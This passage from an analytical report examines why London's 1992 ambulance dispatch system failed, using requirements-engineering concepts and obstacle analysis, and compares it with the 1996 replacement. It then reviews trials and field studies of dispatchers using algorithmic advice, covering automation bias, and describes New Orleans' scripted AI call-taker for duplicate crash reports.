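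*Disaster in London* (Dalcher, 1999) argues that the prevailing culture and the financial climate "played a major role" in the events that led to the failure. The bitter pay dispute, the management cuts and the political pressure for faster ambulances fit this account, but they are easy to overstate. For example, Greenwood and colleagues write that the service cut its 268 senior and middle management posts to 53, whereas according to the inquiry it cut 53 of them, a fifth rather than four-fifths. But Dalcher does not excuse the developers. A companion paper, *Lessons for the future*, compares London with similar projects around the world and emphasizes professionalism and ethics.

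### What evidence would favour one explanation

These explanations partly concern different questions. A false assumption about radio messages can explain why ambulances were late on 26 October, while managers' fear for their jobs can explain why nobody stopped the launch. But the explanations also lead to different predictions.

The same software worked reasonably well in the week after the October collapse, once the control room had returned to its earlier methods. This is evidence against blaming the collapse on programming errors, which should have kept causing failures, or on distrust, since the service could not have repaired its labour relations or its finances in a few days. The comparison is imperfect because the service had also added call takers, but it favours Beynon-Davies's explanation, along with the part of the engineering explanation that concerns requirements rather than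 code. The crash of 4 November was different, because the memory leak behind it would have stopped the computer however good labour relations were.

Testing Dalcher's explanation requires comparing organisations. It would gain support if services with secure budgets and good labour relations had introduced equally ambitious systems without trouble, but no other British emergency service had attempted one. England's FiReControl project had far more money than London's, yet those involved were still slow to share bad news, so a project can have this problem without being short of money. Culture is harder to rule out, partly because outsiders often learn about an organisation's culture only when its failure is investigated.

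The academic accounts may also not be fully independent of each other. Greenwood and colleagues used five sources on the 1992 project and checked that they broadly agreed. One was the inquiry report, and the other four were papers published after it, two of them by Beynon-Davies. The papers may agree with the report and with each other because they relied on the same inquiry.

### How software can meet its specification and still fail

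Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", gives a precise way to describe this problem. Zave writes that, for requirements, the environment around the software is "the only thing". The paper separates three sets of statements. The table illustrates them with the London case and with a traffic-light example from *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023).

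| | Meaning | Traffic lights | London's dispatch software |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, the requirement | What people want to be true in the world | Cars on crossing roads do not collide | The nearest ambulance that is really free goes to the patient |
| S, the specification | How the machine responds to the information it receives | The lights never show green in both directions at once | The software proposes the nearest ambulance that its records show as free |
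| D, the domain assumptions | What the designers take to be true of the world around the machine | Drivers obey the lights and their cars work | The records match every ambulance's real location and status, and the proposed ambulance is the one that goes |

The argument for a design is

D, S ⊢ R

which means that D and S together are enough to prove R. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) explains that, in this scheme, requirements work is complete once someone has found a suitable D and S. The rest is largely a technical matter.

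In London, R follows if D is true, because the records then show correctly which ambulances are free and where they are. The nearest free ambulance on record is therefore the nearest in reality, and it goes to the patient. This proof fails without D, because the records might wrongly list the nearest free ambulance as busy. The software would then meet S by proposing another ambulance, but R would be false. This specification gap is behind the inquiry's finding that the computer had done what its designers intended.

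R can still hold on some calls when D is false. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that each ambulance's record depends on four status reports, each with a 98% chance of arriving. With 100 ambulances on duty, the chance that every record is right is 0.98⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.03%, so D is almost never true. But if every error lists a free ambulance as busy, R fails only when the nearest free ambulance has a wrong record, which is about 8% of the time. This may be why London could operate for months on a false assumption. Allocators who were talking to crews could catch many of the errors one at a time, without anyone having to admit that the design assumed there would be none.

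*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites London among other failures to argue for formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves as intended. Verification might have caught the memory leak of 4 November. But a proof that the program met S would not have helped on 26 October, when D was false. The engineers would have needed to examine the whole argument, including D.

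According to Godfrey and colleagues, when engineers cannot prove the requirement R, either R is unreasonable, the system does too little, or the engineers have not assumed enough about the world. London's designers in effect assumed more. This is tempting because writing down an assumption takes little effort, while building extra checks takes time and money. Godfrey and colleagues recommend asking how likely each assumption is to fail and how serious the failure would be. The designers can then decide whether the system should detect and respond to the failure.

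The kind of assumption that failed also matters. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Van Lamsweerde distinguishes expectations, which prescribe how people or devices should behave, from domain hypotheses, which only describe the world. London's managers could use training to try to meet the expectation that crews would press a button at every stage of a job. But training could not remove a radio black spot, because the assumption that the radio would carry every message was a domain hypothesis. Sackville, the minister who blamed crews for the missing reports, treated all of D as an expectation.

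*Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) notes that stating assumptions openly lets developers check them with whoever is responsible for the equipment. In London, that would have meant asking the crews and Datatrak before writing the software.

### From an obstacle to a design change

Writing down D does little good if nobody considers how it could fail. In *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues say that requirements are often missing because people naturally conceive "over-ideal systems", in which the software and everything around it always behave as expected. Obstacle analysis is a methodical way to counter this tendency. An obstacle is something that could really happen and would prevent the system from meeting a goal. Formally, O is an obstacle to goal G if O is consistent with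 the known facts about the world and, together with those facts, implies that G is false.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier's method has roughly five steps:

1. Divide the overall goal into smaller goals, until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each.
2. Negate each small goal to get its most general obstacle.
3. Use facts about the world to work back from that obstacle to more specific causes.
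4. Choose a response to each cause that matters.
5. Check whether the response gets in the way of any other goal.

They applied this to London. One overall goal was that within three minutes of a call, an ambulance able to arrive within 11 minutes should be on its way. A smaller goal, which was the crew's responsibility, was that the ambulance named on the order printed at the station should be the one that left. The negation of this smaller goal is that the named ambulance does not leave, and one specific cause is that the crew takes a different one, as crews did in 1992. They might do so because they misread the order, because the named ambulance is missing or out of use, or because the station has always worked that way. Crews can take a different ambulance because the printed order gives the location of the incident, which they can reach in any vehicle.

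Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest several responses. They mention only one of the drawbacks listed here, the risk that terminals break down. The others follow from the inquiry's account of how dispatch worked in London.

| Response | Design change | Drawback in London |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the damage | The crew tells the radio operator which ambulance it took, and the operator corrects the record | It needs voice contact, which managers restricted at the cutover |
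| Prevent the swap | A person or device at the station stops any ambulance from leaving without an order | It could hold up an ambulance that a patient needs |
| Remove what makes it possible | The printed order omits the location, which appears only on the terminal in the named ambulance | It is risky if terminals break down |
| Change the goal | The order goes to the station without naming an ambulance, and crews choose | The control room still has to find out which one went |
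| Make swaps rarer | The service rewards or penalises crews | It does nothing when the named ambulance is out of use |

Limiting the damage from swaps looks like the best choice for London, because crews sometimes had good reasons to swap ambulances. The radio operator would need a single command to record that ambulance B had taken ambulance A's job. The command would mark B as busy and prompt the operator to enter whether A was free or out of use. Without it, the records would wrongly show B as free and A as on its way to a patient. The system would still assume that crews report swaps, but no longer that they always take the ambulance they were assigned.

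The weaker assumption can also fail if the crew forgets to call. When an order gets no response, van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest raising an alert so that someone can reassign the job. But each alert is another message for control room staff to deal with, and unresolved exception messages helped to overwhelm them on 26 October. Van Lamsweerde and Letier acknowledge that a response to one obstacle can interfere with other goals, and point out that obstacles can do more harm together than separately, as they did in London.

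It is less clear that obstacle analysis would have saved the 1992 project. Van Lamsweerde and Letier built their model from the inquiry report, so they already knew what had gone wrong. They identified the problems that occurred, but also many that did not. For two of the goals they list about 35 obstacles, and they match fewer than a quarter of these to events in October and November 1992. A project team in 1991 would have had little time to work through such a long list, and would not have known which obstacles would occur. Even so, if the list had included crews forgetting to press a button, the team would have found it harder to defend a design that needed nearly perfect information.

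### The replacement system of 1996

After the 1992 failure, control room staff tried to keep the call-taking part of the software. According to McGrath, who conducted 43 interviews and observed the control room for about 50 hours, this was the one part nobody really wanted to give up. But calls did not always print properly, and staff soon went back to writing them by hand. The service had removed its conveyor belts to make way for the computer, so it had to employ people to carry the slips across the room.

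The next system, CTAK (from "call taking"), did far less than its predecessor. The service developed it in-house, although a parliamentary committee had urged it to consider buying an existing product. A new IT director began by rewiring the control room and replacing the emergency telephones, useful jobs with little risk of another public disaster. Work on CTAK started in April 1995. The system let call takers type in the details of a call, look up the location and print the result for an allocator, but it did not choose the ambulance. At the end of 2001, staff could see ambulances on a computer map but still allocated them largely by hand.

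This was a much easier problem in terms of D, S and R, because London had taken the hardest part of the 1992 problem out of the software instead of solving it. CTAK did not need to know which ambulances were free, so a missing status report could not lead it to propose the wrong one.

Control room staff also had much more influence. The IT director drew a boundary, known as the "Golden Circle", around the 300 people who worked there and kept everyone else out of the project. The team evaluated four solutions and showed prototypes of two to a group of users. The group included some sceptics as well as enthusiasts, because colleagues would take notice if a sceptic changed their mind. Staff got the launch moved from December to January by warning of a computer disaster on New Year's Eve. CTAK's three data-entry screens took nearly nine months to develop, partly because the IT director kept explaining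 the work until everyone could follow it.

Accounts differ on the role of ambulance crews. Greenwood and colleagues say that crews tested and approved equipment before it went into use, while McGrath says they did not even know CTAK's launch date. Both may be right, since crews received other equipment, such as personal radios. But McGrath's account of CTAK is probably more reliable because it draws on interviews with people who had worked on the system. If so, London largely left its crews out of both systems. This did less harm in 1996 because the software no longer depended on them.

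Ambulances responded much faster after the launch in January and February 1996. The arrival times below are from McGrath, and the dispatch times are from Greenwood and colleagues.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance arrived within 8 minutes | 16% (average for 1995) | 36% (last quarter of 1996) |
| Ambulance arrived within 14 minutes | 74% (average for 1995) | 91% (last quarter of 1996) |
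| Service dispatched the call within 3 minutes | 38% | 60% (about September 1996) |

Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from the computer. The health authority had provided an extra £14.8 million on condition that performance improved, and a new management team had been fully in place since April 1994. The service also hired more staff, built a new control room, upgraded its ambulances, planned new rosters, moved staff between stations and had crews wait for calls in their vehicles. Some of the improvement came before CTAK. The share of ambulances arriving within 14 minutes rose from 65% in early 1993 to 74% in 1995, while the control room still worked on paper.

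In 1995, 58% of ambulances arrived between 8 and 14 minutes after the call, or about 10% in each minute. By a rough calculation, raising the share that arrived within eight minutes by 20 percentage points would therefore require saving about two minutes on a typical call. Faster call taking could explain part of that saving, since most calls had taken over three minutes to dispatch, but two minutes would be a large gain from that alone.

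Greenwood and colleagues emphasise how the service treated its staff. They list 24 reasons why managers, control room staff or crews might have opposed the system, such as a loss of status or extra work with no benefit. By their count, the 1992 project dealt at least partly with two of these risks and the 1996 project with 23. They made the list knowing how both projects had ended, which weakens the contrast. The two risks they say the 1992 project dealt with were managers' own doubts and abilities, and it did so largely by making managers fear for their jobs, which also discouraged them from reporting bad news. The comparison also covers only two projects, however many risks are listed. If the treatment of staff made no difference and each project had an even chance of success, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the first would fail and the second succeed.

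### Warnings that also precede success

Every warning about the 1992 project seems more significant now that everyone knows the outcome. To tell whether a warning predicts failure, researchers also need to know how often it comes before success. Suppose that 30% of projects fail, and that 90% of those failures had an unrealistic deadline, but so did 60% of the successes. The chance that a project with an unrealistic deadline will fail is then

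0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

Although nearly every failure in this example had the warning, its presence raises the estimated risk of failure only from 30% to 39%. The real figures are mostly unknown. Greenwood and colleagues note that few large statistical studies have examined how such risk factors relate to the results of computer projects.

London's second attempt is a useful check, because it shared several features that seem ominous in accounts of the first.

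| Feature | 1992 system | 1996 system |
|---|---|---|
| The service chose custom software over an existing product | Yes | Yes |
| The project missed its original launch date | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders were pressing for faster ambulances | Yes | Yes |
| Crews had little part in the design | Yes | Yes, by McGrath's account |
| The software proposed which ambulance to send | Yes | No |
| Control room staff could delay the launch | No | Yes |

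The features that both systems shared cannot by themselves explain why only one collapsed, although they may be more dangerous in combination with others. Both systems launched late, for example, which looks like a symptom of trouble in 1992 but good judgement in 1996. The differences in the last two rows may explain the collapse better, but the two projects also differed in money, managers and much else.

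Judgments of CTAK, the 1996 system, also depend on when they were made. It won a British Computer Society award in 1997. Digital Health's *LAS system crashes again* (2009) describes London's dispatch system failing for nearly two hours on a Saturday night in March 2009, when staff had to use radios and maps. But the service went back to CTAK when the newer CommandPoint system failed in June 2011. Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012) reports that the service then tested CommandPoint three times on real emergency calls before relying on it.

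Hindsight can also make a success look more planned than it was. McGrath rejects the idea that 1992 was an exceptional failure or 1996 an exceptional success. The IT director later described prototyping as a method the team had chosen in advance, but McGrath thinks much of the work was improvised. Members of the user group had been unsure how to ask for changes and how the IT staff would react, which would be surprising if everyone had agreed on the method beforehand.

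The hindsight objection is much weaker when a warning concerns something the design depended on. Many projects survive a tight deadline, but this design needed nearly every message to get through, and radio failures occurred almost daily in the spring of 1992. People could have seen that these were incompatible without knowing what would happen that October.

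## Field studies and trials of dispatchers using algorithmic advice

London's 1996 system left the choice of ambulance to people. Newer software is becoming involved in that choice again, mostly by giving advice that a dispatcher can reject. Its value depends on the quality of the advice and on what competent staff do with it.

### What dispatchers know that is not in the records

Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, studied a two-person team in the Welsh ambulance service's control centre at Cwmbran, which receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day. A critical care clinician and an experienced allocator work 12-hour shifts, watching the list of calls for the whole country. The main ambulance service deals with every call, so the pair only have to find the few patients, about 15 a day, who need an intensive care team at the scene.

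A researcher spent more than 50 hours watching the team at work and about as long again in discussions with staff. In a further 22 hours of observation, the researcher classified each exchange between the pair and with people outside. The team's work involves three main decisions:

1. Whether to open a call, judging from a single line on a list of 100 to 250 calls.
2. Whether to find out more, usually by listening to the call or contacting someone at the scene.
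3. Whether to send a team.

Staff open more than half of all calls, but they get the fullest information on fewer than 2%.

Much of the information they use for the third decision is not in any database. They know which hospital is short of capacity that day, which team has had equipment trouble during the shift, and when a busy team will probably be free. The official record of a crew's skills and equipment is often wrong, so they rely on their own knowledge. They also interpret sounds. If a caller reports a choking child and a baby is crying in the background, the clinician asks whether that baby is the patient, because a child who can cry can breathe.

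The pair kept this knowledge current by talking. On average they exchanged an update on the general situation every four minutes, and in one busy hour 20 of the 22 updates they gave each other were unprompted. Software that advised on sending a team would need the same information, and someone would have to type in every change. Wilson and colleagues judge that this would be too much work and take attention away from patients. London's crews had a similar problem with status reports in 1992.

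The service had previously let call takers flag calls that might interest the critical care team, but they flagged many unsuitable calls and missed many suitable ones. The flags gave the team extra work with no benefit, and the service removed them. People produced these flags, so false alarms are not unique to algorithms.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that an algorithm would help most with the first decision, by showing a simple score beside each call on the list. The information it needs is already in one system, opening a call takes one click, and staff could correct a sample of scores on each shift. Staff strongly preferred this use of an algorithm to advice on whether to send a team.

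The proposal is sensible, but the study did not test it, and a wrong score does little harm only if it is too high. If a seriously ill patient gets a low score, staff may never open the call. The algorithm would also be hard to train on past results. A patient who dies before the team can treat them looks the same in the records as a patient who never needed the team, and the records contain little information about patients who should have had a team but did not get one.

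### What ambulance crews expect from AI

Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians. Nineteen said that information gets distorted as it passes from the caller through dispatchers to the crew. One said that New York's dispatchers use the label "injury major" for anything from a hurt toe to an amputation. An algorithm trained on such labels would have the same problem.

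Nineteen of the 25 also worried about AI's accuracy, 15 about extra mental load and distraction, 11 about losing professional autonomy, and nine about over-reliance and the loss of skills. Few had used AI for their ambulance work, and those who had mostly used it for reports and study, so the interviews are better evidence of why crews might reject a tool than of what the tool would do. Their worries suggest that staff might either ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and experiments have found both.

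### The Copenhagen trial

Few researchers have tested dispatch algorithms on new cases as they arise. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a review of the field, cites a single randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the software's help. That trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), tested a machine-learning model trained on past calls. The model analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen as people spoke and alerted the dispatcher if it detected signs of cardiac arrest. Speed matters because survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions (*To explain or not to explain?*).

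Between September 2018 and December 2019 the model analysed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847 as possible cardiac arrests. The researchers randomised whether dispatchers saw the alert for 5,242 of these calls. Removing false alarms and other unsuitable calls left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

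On paper the model was better than the dispatchers at finding cardiac arrests, but it also raised many more false alarms:

| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Share of other calls correctly ruled out | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected cardiac arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

Cardiac arrests are so rare that a dispatcher would be right to expect most alerts to be false, even if the model wrongly flags only 2.6% of other calls. Among 100,000 calls, about 660 would be cardiac arrests. The model would flag about 560 of these, along with almost 2,600 other calls.

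The trial's design also left little room for the alerts to improve recognition. It included only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those cardiac arrests without help. Even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had planned the trial to detect.

Still, dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests while the alert was on their screens, an example of disuse, or neglecting advice that would have helped. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that acting on every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency runs, or about 28 for each additional arrest caught. Whether the extra runs are worthwhile depends on who else is waiting for those ambulances.

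False alarms are a likely reason for the disuse, but the trial did not vary their number, so it cannot prove this. The researchers regretted not training dispatchers more. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the model's alerts came with no explanation, so dispatchers could not quickly tell correct alerts from false ones.

Doctors have also failed to benefit from a capable model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but that improvement does not help doctors who disregard the model's answers.

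### The Swedish trial

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. Their trial, MADLAD, ran at two Swedish dispatch centres from February 2021 to December 2024. It studied situations in which an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting for one.

The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In randomly chosen cases, the software then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, using red for a high-confidence prediction and orange otherwise. With or without a mark, the dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls and then sent the ambulance. The researchers counted the choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs, such as pulse and breathing, later proved to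 be the worst or tied for the worst.

| How the patient was chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without the advice | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers with the advice | 68.3% |
| By always following the advice (estimate) | 72.2% |

The advice nearly doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance, from 6.8 to 12.6 percentage points. But the trial ended with 1,245 usable comparisons instead of the planned 1,500, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that using different random numbers to fill in missing vital signs could have made the result non-significant. The trial measured how ill patients were when help reached them, but not whether the advice improved their health afterwards.

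Unlike Copenhagen's dispatchers, the Swedish ones mostly used the advice. They sent the ambulance to the model's preferred patient 80.9% of the time when they could see which patient was marked, and 54.0% of the time when they could not. Some may even have repeated the comparison when they were randomly assigned no advice, which would explain why the group with advice was larger.

One plausible reason is timing. In Sweden the dispatcher asked for advice when a choice was unavoidable, and following it used no extra resources because the ambulance had to go to someone. In Copenhagen the alert appeared during a conversation, and following it meant sending an emergency response that might be unnecessary. However, the two trials differed in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

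Dispatchers with the advice also sent the ambulance sooner, a median of 96 seconds after the comparison versus 202 seconds without it. The advice may have settled difficult choices, or dispatchers and nurses may have discussed them less.

The trial does not show that the software could have made these choices alone. Dispatchers had instructions to leave out cases in which the patients' locations or conditions at the scene affected the decision, such as when someone was outdoors in the cold, so they had already done the part of the work that depends most on the kind of knowledge Wilson and colleagues found in Wales.

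### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so expertise gave only partial protection.

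Other experiments give much lower figures, partly because their percentages are calculated differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while good advice corrected 29 mistakes. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with good advice, whereas the mammogram figures cover only cases with wrong advice. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

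Automation bias also depends on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online volunteers with no stake in the answer, and the evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. This is somewhat reassuring about dispatchers, though the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were also doing familiar work.

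Most of these experiments test only whether people follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, acknowledges that its design leaves out the other form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. That form may be the greater danger for a dispatcher who uses scores to decide which calls to open.

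### Why more confidence is a poor target

Spangler and colleagues suggest that services need to learn how to build trust in such tools, and their data give this some support. The dispatch nurses went against the advice about 19% of the time, which lowered the share of correct choices from an estimated 72.2% to 68.3%. By a rough calculation, they were correct in those cases about 20 percentage points less often than the model. They may sometimes have known something important that vital signs do not capture, but probably not often enough to explain the whole gap.

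The same data are a reason not to increase dispatchers' trust in all of the model's advice equally. The advice was correct 78.5% of the time when the model was confident and 67.4% when it was not, yet dispatchers followed the two kinds almost equally often, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time. If dispatchers had followed only the confident advice and made the other choices themselves, 71.8% of choices would have been correct, almost as many as if they had always followed the model.

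How often dispatchers accept advice is a bad measure of success. Suppose software recommends which of two patients to choose in 100 cases and is right in 80. A dispatcher who always agrees makes 80 correct choices. Another, who accepts 75 of the 80 good recommendations and rejects 15 of the 20 bad ones, makes 90. Yet the first dispatcher would look better in a survey of confidence or a count of accepted advice.

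Confidence can also discourage checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its errors if they viewed AI favourably, or if a correction took extra effort. Distrust can be justified, as it partly was among London's staff in 1992. To improve decisions, a service should reduce false alarms and make mistakes easier to spot and correct, whether or not this raises confidence.

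### Losing awareness and skill

Operators notice failures more slowly when they watch an automated system than when they do the task themselves, because their attention drifts, according to research summarised by Hou and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues saw that staff can quickly lose track of the situation even without automation. When both members of the Welsh team were busy with other tasks, nobody looked at the list for between a few minutes and more than half an hour, and they then had to work out what had changed. If software watched the list all day, staff could have to catch up in the same way whenever it failed.

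Loss of skill is harder to study because it may take years. The Swedish trial allows a limited test because dispatchers used the advice in some cases and worked without it in others. If the advice had eroded their judgement, their unaided choices should have become worse over the trial's nearly four years. The researchers found no such trend, but they could not rule out a fall of up to 2% a month in the odds of a correct choice, or about 60% over the whole period. Together, the dispatchers also made only about 40 comparisons a month, half of them without advice, so they had little chance to become dependent on it.

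The Copenhagen trial shows why dispatchers still need to be able to recognise cardiac arrests without algorithmic help. The servers were too small, and a quarter of the calls went unanalysed because of downtime. On those calls, dispatchers who had come to rely on the alerts would have had to work without them.

### Advice that states how sure it is

Dispatch software usually gives a single estimate of how long an ambulance will take. In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch*, Abid, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) add a range that should contain the real time in about 90% of cases. They train a model on past journeys, measure its errors on other past journeys, and find the margin that covers 90% of those errors. The range for each new journey is the model's estimate plus or minus this margin.

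Suppose ambulance A should arrive in 10 minutes, give or take 5, and ambulance B in 11 minutes, give or take 1. Abid and colleagues point out that B may be the safer choice if the patient needs help within 12 minutes. If the errors follow a bell curve, A has about a 74% chance of arriving by then and B about 95%. But if the patient needs help within 8 minutes, A has about a 25% chance and B has almost none. Dispatchers therefore need to know how urgent the case is to make use of these error ranges.

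A fixed margin of 8.8 minutes covered 89.1% of 20,738 past ambulance journeys in the Skåne region of Sweden, but only about 83% of the longest quarter of them. A margin adjusted to each journey covered between 88.9% and 91.6% in every quarter. A good overall rate can therefore hide poor estimates for people who live far from an ambulance. Only about 11% of the journeys were emergencies, so the margins might need further work before dispatchers use them for the most urgent calls.

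Abid and colleagues did not test whether the ranges change dispatchers' decisions. The red and orange marks in the Swedish trial barely changed how often dispatchers followed the advice, so displaying uncertainty may not be enough. Software could instead withhold advice when its uncertainty is high. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that withholding advice in this way reduced the harm from wrong advice but led to more missed cases.

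A range also covers only the uncertainty that the model can measure. In London in 1992, whenever the nearest ambulance was missing from the list of free ones, narrow ranges for the others would have made a wrong choice look more reliable.

### What simulated calls cannot show

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulated an AI agent that handles the whole call instead of advising a human dispatcher. A second agent played the caller, and four physicians rated 100 of the resulting conversations. The dispatcher agent contacted the right other services, such as the police, in 94% of cases and gave advice in 91%. Most ratings of the advice's helpfulness were high.

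These results show that an agent can follow a dispatch protocol in a plausible conversation. They are weak evidence of how it would cope with real callers, because the simulated callers were built from hospital records and imitated the language of five real 911 calls. The caller and dispatcher agents also used the same reference material on 32 types of emergency, so the callers' problems probably fitted the dispatcher's categories better than real problems do.

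The simulation also could not test whether help would arrive, because a language model wrote the replies from the police and other services. The researchers calculated the response times from the conversation rather than measuring them, and their figure of 1.8 seconds for life-threatening cases excludes the time the computer took to produce an answer. No dispatchers worked with the agent, so the study provides no evidence on whether they would notice its mistakes.

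A hundred calls are also too few to reveal rare failures. If an agent made a dangerous mistake in one call out of 500, the mistake would have an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 simulated calls. At the Welsh centre, with nearly 2,000 calls a day, the agent would make that mistake about four times a day.

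## AI call-takers and new dispatch software in emergency centres in 2026

Simulated calls cannot show how AI performs with real callers, but some American emergency centres already use it on real calls. Most use it only for non-emergency numbers. New Orleans also uses it for a narrow class of 911 calls, and in Seattle it advises the dispatchers who answer medical calls.

A survey of 740 emergency communications professionals found that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that AI would never replace human staff.

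Without details of who sponsored the survey and how they found respondents, the 42% is only a rough sign of interest in AI and weak evidence of how many centres let AI talk to callers. A supplier that polled its own customers, for example, would probably get a higher figure. "Evaluating" could mean that a manager has watched a demonstration. The survey counted people rather than centres, so a large centre with ten respondents might count ten times. A random sample of 740 would have a margin of error of only about 3.6 percentage points, but people interested in AI are more likely to answer questions about it, and a bigger sample does not fix that.

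### How New Orleans filters repeat reports of a crash

A typical car crash in New Orleans brings 20 or more 911 calls, according to Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. Call takers cannot tell what a waiting call is about, so someone reporting a heart attack may queue behind a dozen drivers reporting the same crash. Karl Fasold, who runs the city's 911 agency, estimates that it is about 40% understaffed.

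The agency therefore uses an AI tool from the company Carbyne. Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Someone reports a crash, and the agency notifies responders.
2. Another 911 call arrives while every call taker is busy.
3. The software checks whether this call comes from within 200 metres of the crash. If not, the caller waits for a person as usual.
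4. The AI answers as New Orleans 911, names the place where the crash happened and asks whether that is the reason for the call.
5. Any answer except "yes", in any language, sends the caller back to the queue for a person.
6. If the answer is "yes", the AI says that 911 knows about the accident. It asks callers who were involved or who have more information to stay on the line, and says that others may hang up.

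The AI follows a fixed script and is closer to a telephone menu that recognises speech than to an AI agent, though some reports call it one. According to Fox News, it is not a large language model and cannot end a call, send a vehicle or decide how urgent a call is.

Accounts differ on when the AI answers. GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* says anyone calling from within 200 metres of a live accident goes straight to it. If so, a person having a heart attack near a crash would have to go through the AI before reaching a call taker, even if one was free. The agency has repeatedly said the AI answers only when all call takers are busy, and it is probably right about its own system.

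### When a "yes" is wrong

Sending callers to a person by default is a good safeguard because it works even if the AI does not understand the emergency. However, it protects only callers who say something other than "yes". Suppose a passing driver rings to report a second crash 150 metres from the first. The AI names a location that sounds right, so the driver says "yes" and hangs up. Fasold told Audacy that the agency does not treat such a call as abandoned, so nobody would ring back.

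Stephen Wood, a former flight paramedic, thinks the biggest risk is mistaking separate incidents for the same one. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), he recalls a team treating a badly injured person when a call came in about a similar injury nearby. The call was about a different crash, but dispatchers assumed it was the same one until somebody wondered why anyone would report it 20 minutes later.

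People made that mistake, just as London's staff sometimes misjudged duplicate calls, so it would be unfair to compare the AI with perfect judgement. But a person also noticed the odd timing, and the agency's description of its tool mentions no check on the first crash's age. A simple improvement would be to send callers to a person once a crash is more than, say, 15 minutes old.

The agency says it reviewed every call the tool handled in its first three months and found no errors of either kind. This is encouraging but does not rule out rare errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* reports that the tool handled more than 3,500 events in 90 days. If the review covered about 3,500 calls, the error rate could still be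 as high as one in 1,200, or about 12 errors a year.

Reviewers may also have been unable to detect the most important kind of error by listening to recordings. A driver who says "yes" and hangs up sounds the same whichever crash the driver saw. To find such an error, someone would have to compare the call with later reports of other incidents nearby.

The Bourbon Street attack of 1 January 2025, in which a driver rammed a truck into a crowd, was a harder test. Fasold said that the AI answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person, and that the agency's records listed the attack as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. The handover worked and the delay was short, but under the agency's rules the first callers should not have reached the AI unless a crash had already been reported nearby. If one had, the attack is a real example of a new emergency happening inside the area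 set around an earlier one.

### What the tool saves and when it began

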